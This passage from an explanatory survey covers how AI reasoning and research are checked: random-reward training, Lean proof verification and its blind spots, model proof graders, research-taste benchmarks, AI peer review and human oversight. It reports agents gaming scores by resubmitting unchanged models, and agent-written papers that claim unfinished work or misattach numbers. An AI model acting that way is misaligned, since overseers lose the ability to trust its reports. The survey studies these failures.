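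A much weaker outside signal can also help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool-based check to give some votes more weight. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the check accepted were right, according to Gupta and Joshi, but the weighted vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same check to discard votes instead made results worse.

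### Random rewards that raised scores

Gains from self-generated rewards are hard to interpret because random rewards, which carry no information about correctness (their *J* is zero), have produced gains too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards based on the true answers. The improvement from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama models gained little or got worse.

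The researchers who found this attribute it to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. They think clipping favours text the model was already likely to produce, which for this model includes solutions written in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

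*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with a newer test, LiveMathBench, on which random rewards helped only slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests the gains came from better formatting.

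Memorised answers may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo-2, another open model, and found that the results depended on the starting model and the prompt. Even when random tokens replaced the question, training went very differently with an instruction to solve a maths problem than without one. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

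This dispute affects the headline result for majority voting, because Zuo and colleagues' jump from 12.9% to 40.2% came from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a benchmark that Gupta and Joshi say may have been in its training data. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gain for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 with the same method. But of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, most use mathematics, and few go beyond 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi recommend that future studies include a random-reward run, a second model family and problems newer than the model.

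## Reasoning checked by a proof program

In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning in a proof without relying on anyone's judgment of the argument. A person or model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* then accepts or rejects the whole proof.

### How the kernel works

A proof in Lean that the fraction 16/64 equals 1/4 can take three lines. In plain words, they are:

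1. 16 = 16 × 1 and 64 = 16 × 4, so 16/64 = (16 × 1)/(16 × 4).
2. By a theorem in Lean's library, (*c* × *a*)/(*c* × *b*) = *a*/*b* whenever *c* is not 0.
3. 16 is not 0, so the theorem applies and gives 1/4.

The kernel confirms the multiplications, the condition on *c* and the match between the result and the statement. If the author leaves out the fact that 16 is not 0, the kernel rejects the proof. Crossing out the 6s also fails, because it would need a theorem that allows cancelling shared digits. Nobody can prove that theorem, because the rule gives the wrong answer for 13/39.

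Checking a formal proof is a stricter test than the arithmetic checks that researchers have used to reward reasoning steps, which confirm that a claim is true without checking why. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. Each symbol and rule has one precise meaning, and the proof consists of separate units with stated premises and conclusions, so a program can check them one at a time. A proof that passes is equally valid however the model found it, even if the model guessed a thousand times or wrote a nonsensical reasoning trace.

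### What the kernel leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Lean treats plain whole numbers as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers rounds down. 16/64 and 1/4 are then both 0, so the kernel accepts "16/64 = 1/4". It also accepts "13/39 = 1/9", which is false for fractions.

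In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such flaws in five collections of Lean statements used to test theorem-proving models. Their programs scanned 13 released versions, containing about 10,000 problems in total, and reported 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for example about a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor (Lean defines 2/0 as 0). In 398 cases, the programs proved that something was wrong. Both totals can count the same mistake more than once, because a problem can appear in several versions. One collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 cases, largely because it declares statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

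A faulty statement can be too easy to prove. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. Other faulty statements are impossible to prove. Two models solved none of 20 problems with proven defects, but after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so its score may be too high or too low.

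Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, and they make a statement worthless because any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. The statement had seemed faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language, but a review of the proof showed that two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably conflict.

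Valid theorems can also be irrelevant. *ProofVMM* (2026) examined an AI agent's contribution that included 21 theorems accepted by the kernel, none of which supported the result the project needed. The agent had spent several turns on lemmas about a product of 1,152² input vectors, but in the project's files 1,152 was the number of coefficients in a polynomial.

The surrounding software can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without an ordinary kernel check, and at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the community has released a stricter checking program that allows only a short list of axioms.

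Language models can help compare formal statements with the originals, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Mismatches are a greater risk when a model writes the formal statement itself. Yin points out that in one step-by-step Lean checker, the kernel verifies proofs of whatever statement the model wrote.

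Chen and colleagues found that only 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check in their training system were right. They attribute the system's errors to the stages before the proof check, which translate the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement. Only 75.9% of the answers that a model judge accepted were right, but the judge accepted 96.1% of the right answers, compared with 88.0% for the Lean system.

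### The division of labour in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

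Three of OpenAI's most prominent results that year also had computer-checked proofs, but each left something for people to judge. The first, in September, showed that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove a different theorem, that this can also happen without the force. Credit for the September result is in dispute, which a proof checker can't resolve.

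In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, on the theory's "mass gap", was still open in late November.

In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the main result was checked in Lean. The result concerns spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, so it does not contradict Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture.

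Once people agree on the statement, a formal proof can replace much of the refereeing. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a proof from November 2026 that dozens of people rebuilt on their own computers within a day. Several independently written checkers accepted it. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, then certified both the statement and the proof without any journal review. On a reviewer's advice, the mathematician who tells this story tried to formalise one of his own arguments before resubmitting it. After months of work with AI coding agents, he found the exact point where it failed.

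Formal proofs of software have the same limit, because they show only that a program meets its specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a mistake in the specification can be as dangerous as a bug in the program. When researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, they had to revise the formal specification extensively to match the behaviour they intended.

### Proofs written in prose

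Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack many of the concepts used in current research, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. Someone therefore has to check the proof by reading it, and until recently models did this poorly. In an informal test of early reasoning models, the blog Lemmata gave o3-mini-high its own flawed solution to a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The model gave it full marks all four times, while DeepSeek's R1 found the flaw in two of four attempts. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a better-known study of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, also found that model graders were far too generous.

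Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train this weakness away. Their method has three parts:

- A *verifier* reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
- A *meta-verifier* reads the verifier's report and judges whether the problems it lists exist and justify the score.
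- A *generator* writes proofs and then assesses them in the same format as the verifier.

Human experts scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier earned a reward for matching their scores. But a verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports and trained the meta-verifier on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs were no less accurate.

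The generator's reward depends on both its proof and its self-assessment. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the score the generator gives itself and *m* the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment, then for a correctly formatted response

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The table shows what this formula rewards when *m* is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
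|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming success, and a still higher reward for repairing the proof. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. But *s* is the verifier's assessment, so the generator still gets the full reward if both miss a flaw.

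This risk grows as people do less of the checking. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled new proofs without human help. A proof got a perfect label if repeated checks found no genuine problem, so a proof with a flaw that the models consistently overlooked would also get one. Shao and colleagues say their quality checks agreed well with experts, but give no figure.

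Experts also graded the final results. For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proofs. So the verifier was good enough to improve proofs at competition level, but these problems are short and self-contained, and researchers know in advance that each has a solution.

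Barkallah and colleagues use the structure of formal proofs but keep the proofs in prose. A model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its premises and conclusion stated, then checks each module assuming that the ones it relies on are correct. In one olympiad solution, a lemma established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the model caught the discrepancy when it checked that module.

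With repeated checks, the modular method and a model reading the original proof both found around 90% of the errors in competition solutions. On research papers with errors their authors had later corrected, the modular method found considerably more errors than the model reading the original. Both the rewriting and the checking still depend on a model's judgment, so a module can pass because the model misread it in both steps.

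### Experts and models on research problems

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced it in February, set no formal grading scheme. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the first solutions nearly impossible to check.

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited about 30 expert referees and ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that at least two referees graded each of 39 solutions from four systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees considered a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the correction themselves.

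The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A grader that rewards detail could overrate such solutions. Barkallah and colleagues turned some of the referees' reports into a test with 16 proofs and 24 known errors. Their modular method again did better than a model reading the whole proof, finding more of the errors at the same rate of false alarms.

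The third round, in October, gives indirect evidence about how systems judge their own proofs. Referees graded anonymous solutions on a scale from −1 to 1, with no answer counting as 0. First Proof (2026) introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to withhold wrong answers. If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

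GPT-6 Astra submitted ten solutions, and the experts judged seven correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. Only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. Siege was more selective than Astra, but a smaller share of its submissions were correct. Some of the answers it withheld might have been correct, so these figures don't show how well it sorted good proofs from bad. Every solution submitted by Humanize, which is built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

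ProofCouncil, which combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine of the ten problems. It cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone, so part of its advantage may come from more attempts and computing power. These comparisons don't replace a direct test, in which each system would state its confidence in every proof and the organisers would compare that with the referees' verdicts.

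### Translating everyday reasoning into logic

Some researchers want to give ordinary reasoning the same kind of mechanical check. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model split each step of its reasoning into premises, unstated background assumptions and a conclusion. A step might combine the premise "Tom is Anna's father" with the assumption "a father is a parent" to conclude that Tom is Anna's parent. A model translates all three into formal logic, and a program called a *solver* tests whether the premises and assumptions could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the step is valid.

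The system also checks whether the premises come from the problem and whether the added assumptions are acceptable. If a step scores too low, the model rewrites it before continuing. The solver can prove that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises, whereas a process reward model predicts whether a step is sound. Judging which assumptions are acceptable still relies on a model.

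The method works best when a problem already resembles formal logic. On ProofWriter, a set of rule-based puzzles, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.3% to 79.9%. On LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions in ordinary language, Gemini 2.5's accuracy increased slightly, but the share of its steps that the solver could not verify rose from 63.1% to 68.6%. A step can be correct and still go unverified if the translation is malformed or the solver cannot decide the question.

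Verified steps can also lead to wrong answers. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's steps that passed the solver rose from about 62% to 89%, but its accuracy stayed at about 22%, worse than random guessing among the three possible answers.

The legal memo on keeping customers' records shows why translation is difficult. If the statute and the memo use "records" in different senses but the translator gives both the same symbol, the solver will accept an argument that depends on confusing them. A translator who gives them different symbols has already made the legal judgment that the check was supposed to test. If the memo omits an exception in another law, the premises will omit it too, and the solver can correctly confirm that the conclusion follows from those incomplete premises.

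## Judging research that cannot be tested quickly

A proof checker can usually check a proof within minutes. People can tell how good a research plan is only by carrying it out, which may take months, and many plans are never carried out. A safety argument can take even longer to test, because a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the system fails.

Two Anthropic studies from August 2026 show how much difference a quick test makes. In one, AI agents developed training methods to make models safer, and their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on a set of benchmarks. In the other, models had to say which of two safety research proposals was better, with no experiment to help them. The best model agreed with an expert's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for other experts.

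### Ideas that take half an hour to test

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It repeated this for up to 48 hours and could read what the other four had found.

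On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the fractions together before taking a root, so a method that left even one benchmark at its baseline scored zero overall.

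The 28 researchers had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues turned these ideas into code and scored them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

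Methods in this study are judged by measured results, and for all ten failures the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The researchers had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and researchers' results as directly comparable. The study shows that agents can find good methods by trying many when each trial takes half an hour, but it does not test whether they could have picked the best ones in advance.

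Agents can also try to cheat when their results are measured. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring judgment, again by scoring results. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem and interprets them, while a separate coding agent carries them out. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". Across eight tasks, the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, got a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is fairly clear, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

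In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem, and the model sees each result before planning the next experiment. Choosing a problem seems to be harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies in political economy than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Whether one question is better than another is a matter of opinion, and so is the quality of most research proposals.

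### Expert agreement in place of an answer key

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used expert opinion as their yardstick. They built their benchmark in four steps:

1. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 93 research proposals by human researchers and had it work out questions that might have motivated them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45 in total.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals, three for each question.
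3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them read each group of three. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

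This left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals.

Nobody has carried out these proposals, so no result can show which was better. Agreement between experts is the best available substitute, because it suggests that they are responding to something in the proposal and not just to personal preference. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance, and even a model with excellent judgment could not have matched labels that noisy. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and an estimated 77% for the final set of pairs.

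Discussion can increase agreement among reviewers without making their judgments more reliable. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of grant review in which members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels agreed less. Baig and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each of their labels with scores from two researchers who had not taken part in the discussion.

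Experts who agree can still be wrong, and some of their disagreements have no right answer. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to researchers giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Experiments could settle many disagreements about whether a technique works, but they could not settle how much novelty should count.

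Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. Every other model was within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 4.8, the model used by the successful agents in the other study. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were only 92 pairs. The human estimate is based on 85 pairs and has a margin of about nine points. Both margins should be wider, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is probably real, but the ranking of the models below it is unreliable.

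On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 77% given a margin of error of about ten points. The 69% score also implies that Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how directly a proposal answered the question, but the models often judged by that anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Some of Fable 5's shortfall therefore comes from misapplying the instructions, although 18 pairs is a very small sample.

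One objection to the comparison is that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, which is ten minutes per proposal for projects meant to last months. The models wrote a few thousand tokens at most. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often or changed the preferences used as correct answers. They also reached their choices partly through discussion, which the models had no chance to do. The fairest reading is that the models did worse than experts who had briefly discussed the proposals.

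Newer models did not always do better. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although it came out after Fable 5 and was among the leading models on general tests of agents. The lowest score of any model, about 41%, is consistent with guessing on a test this small.

### Unsound plans that models approve

TASTE is about judging which of two proposals is better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more basic question of whether a proposed experiment could test its hypothesis at all. A plan might fail, for example, because it compares a new method with a weak alternative or lets test data leak into training.

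Ho and colleagues started from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and left out the results. Reviewers had scored each paper's soundness separately from its other qualities, and Ho and colleagues used those soundness scores as labels. They kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 sound plans and 458 unsound ones.

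With an ordinary prompt, twelve models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound plans. A stricter prompt included an instruction to judge a plan unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound plans approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Difference (Youden's *J*) | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The strict prompt removed most of the false approvals, but it also made the models reject nearly two thirds of the sound plans. Youden's *J* hardly changed, so on average the models approved fewer plans without getting better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. If 300 of 1,000 plans were sound, 35% of the plans approved under the ordinary prompt would be sound, compared with 44% under the strict prompt.

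Individual models differed widely from the averages. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the ordinary prompt (*J* = 0.39). With the strict prompt, it rejected every plan, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.25 to 0.39. A developer would have to tune the prompt separately for each model, using plans whose quality is already known. The models date from early 2026 or before.

This comparison again relies on opinion, and the reviewers, unlike the models, had read the whole paper, including the results. They might have marked down a reasonable plan because it was carried out badly. To check, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher read each plan, and TASTE's 53% shows how poorly one expert's first opinion may predict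 another's.

### The same ideas before and after the experiments

Expert opinion would be a good substitute for results if it predicted them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having people carry out ideas that experts had already rated. The ideas were about language models, and 19 were written by human researchers and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

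The researchers recruited 43 people with research experience and assigned each a randomly chosen idea on a topic they knew. The participants did not know whether a person or the AI had written the idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

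| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but when each idea counts once, these later differences are small enough to be chance, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. For expected effectiveness, they fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas.

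Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. People working on AI ideas spent fewer hours (94 against 113), but reviewers gave both groups similar ratings for their code and their faithfulness to the original idea. The AI system that wrote the ideas is now old, and a current model's ideas might hold up better.

The final scores in this study are still opinions, but they come from people who had seen the experiments. The most important finding for other studies is that the first scores predicted these later ones poorly. The correlations were mostly weak, and the one for how exciting the AI ideas were was moderately negative. TASTE's labels record experts' opinions of AI-written proposals before anyone has tried them, so a model could match those labels perfectly and still choose the proposal that would have worked less well.

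Si and colleagues could revise the first opinions because someone ran the experiments. For some safety arguments, nobody can safely run such experiments in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could contain errors that neither the agents nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. These errors could leave developers wrongly confident that a system is safe.

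### Papers and the records behind them

A finished paper gives a judge more information than a plan does, but the judge usually has to trust that it describes the work accurately, and AI agents often describe their work inaccurately.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents carry out research projects from start to finish. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. It had to submit a new paper with its code and experiment logs.

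None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether the paper is consistent with the agent's own records. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some had several of these faults. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

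The check is strict because one failed item fails the paper, but 104 papers would still fail if passing 90% of the items were enough. A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Astra did the grading and also came first. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) re-examined the same papers and graded a sample with a second judge. This judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the figure of 114 depends heavily on the grader. *Beyond fabrication* also found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's files, attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. These errors mislead readers as much as invented numbers do, and they are harder to catch because the numbers do appear in the files.

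The standard for integrity is close to a fact, since the logs either contain the reported result or do not, although a model made the comparison. Whether a paper would satisfy the scientist is a matter of expert opinion. The scientists wrote that opinion down in advance, and a model then applied it.

The agents had many chances to catch these faults. They had no time limit, and whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, up to five times. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script listed them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. Because the program took its list of experiments from the script instead of the plan, it reported 41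 of 41 complete when four planned experiments were missing.

A reader who sees only the paper can do little better than guess. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which audits of AI-written research were right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of the work, on a balanced set where guessing would have scored about 50%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that in the ResearchArena project, automated reviewers given only the manuscript rated the best agent's papers level with the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that took the code and logs into account showed that this rating was too high.

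Researchers who have already done the same work may be the best judges of an agent's research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) proposes *shadow evaluations*, in which an agent tackles the research question of a paper it has not seen and the paper's authors examine the result. This method still relies on expert opinion, but these experts know what a thorough investigation of the question found. It is hard to use widely because each evaluation needs a finished study that the agent can't look up and authors willing to spend time on the comparison.

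### AI peer reviewers

The Cat Anomaly's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a December 2026 study of AI peer review. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the AI reviews with the human reviews and the conferences' decisions.

As a panel, the eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is respectable, since a typical conference paper has three or four reviewers, but eight independent reviewers should do much better. The models probably fell short because their errors were correlated, a problem that also limited panels of model judges in other studies. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

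Even combined, the eight reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. This measure counts every human criticism, fair or not, and excludes problems that only the models noticed.

Wei and colleagues also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper based on its reviews. All nine reached the opposite decision from the conference on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human ones. Part of this difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on the same human reviews.

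An AI reviewer's rating can depend more on the choice of model than on the paper. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four of six AI reviewers rated between 80% and 99% of 150 papers as worth at least a weak acceptance, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for only 7% to 17%. For comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026. A conference could correct for a lenient model by raising the bar, but disagreement about which papers are better is harder to correct, and the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

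Planting errors in a paper gives a more reliable test of a reviewer than human opinion does, because the researchers know what is wrong with the paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real scientific papers and used a panel of models to judge which ones each AI review had caught. One of the researchers checked the panel's verdicts on a randomly chosen astrophysics paper and agreed with 127 of 132. By the researcher's count, an average review caught 31% of the errors planted in that paper, but this figure comes from a single paper and there were no human reviewers for comparison. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a harsher test in which researchers submitted fabricated papers to AI reviewers, which accepted up to 82% of them under the conditions most favourable to the deception.

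Human reviews are also becoming a less independent standard, because many reviewers now use AI. One estimate, cited in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, is that at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews in 2024 were written with AI assistance. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that AI reviewers take many of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, which human reviewers used to treat as secondary. It also found that the appendix's share of the weaknesses listed by human reviewers rose from 8.4% in earlier years to 27.6% in recent reviews, a sign of AI influence. If AI and human reviewers agree more in future, some of that agreement may come from people copying the AI.

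## What human overseers can check

People cannot read everything that AI agents produce, and AI reviewers are not yet reliable enough to read it for them. So whoever is responsible for the agents has to decide which work to check and how closely.

### Judging the work and judging its source

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. To judge a physics textbook, a reader can check the derivations or find out who wrote it and how reliable the author's earlier books were, and most people do some of both.

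Carlsmith's distinction between outputs and process differs from the distinction between outcome checks and process checks. In Carlsmith's sense, the conclusion of a legal memo and the argument for it are both outputs. To evaluate the process, someone would study the model that wrote the memo, for example by testing it on cases with known answers or examining its internal workings. The aim is to use the model's behavior where people can check its work well to predict its behavior where they can't. People routinely rely on such evidence about their colleagues, but they have less of it about AI systems.

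How much a reader can judge from the output alone depends on the field. In some work, a single number measures success, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In ordinary experimental science, no number settles whether a study was well designed, but further experiments expose many mistakes, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. In philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements persist. Carlsmith calls this last kind *conceptual research*, and he thinks it includes some safety work, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether an overall plan would keep a system safe.

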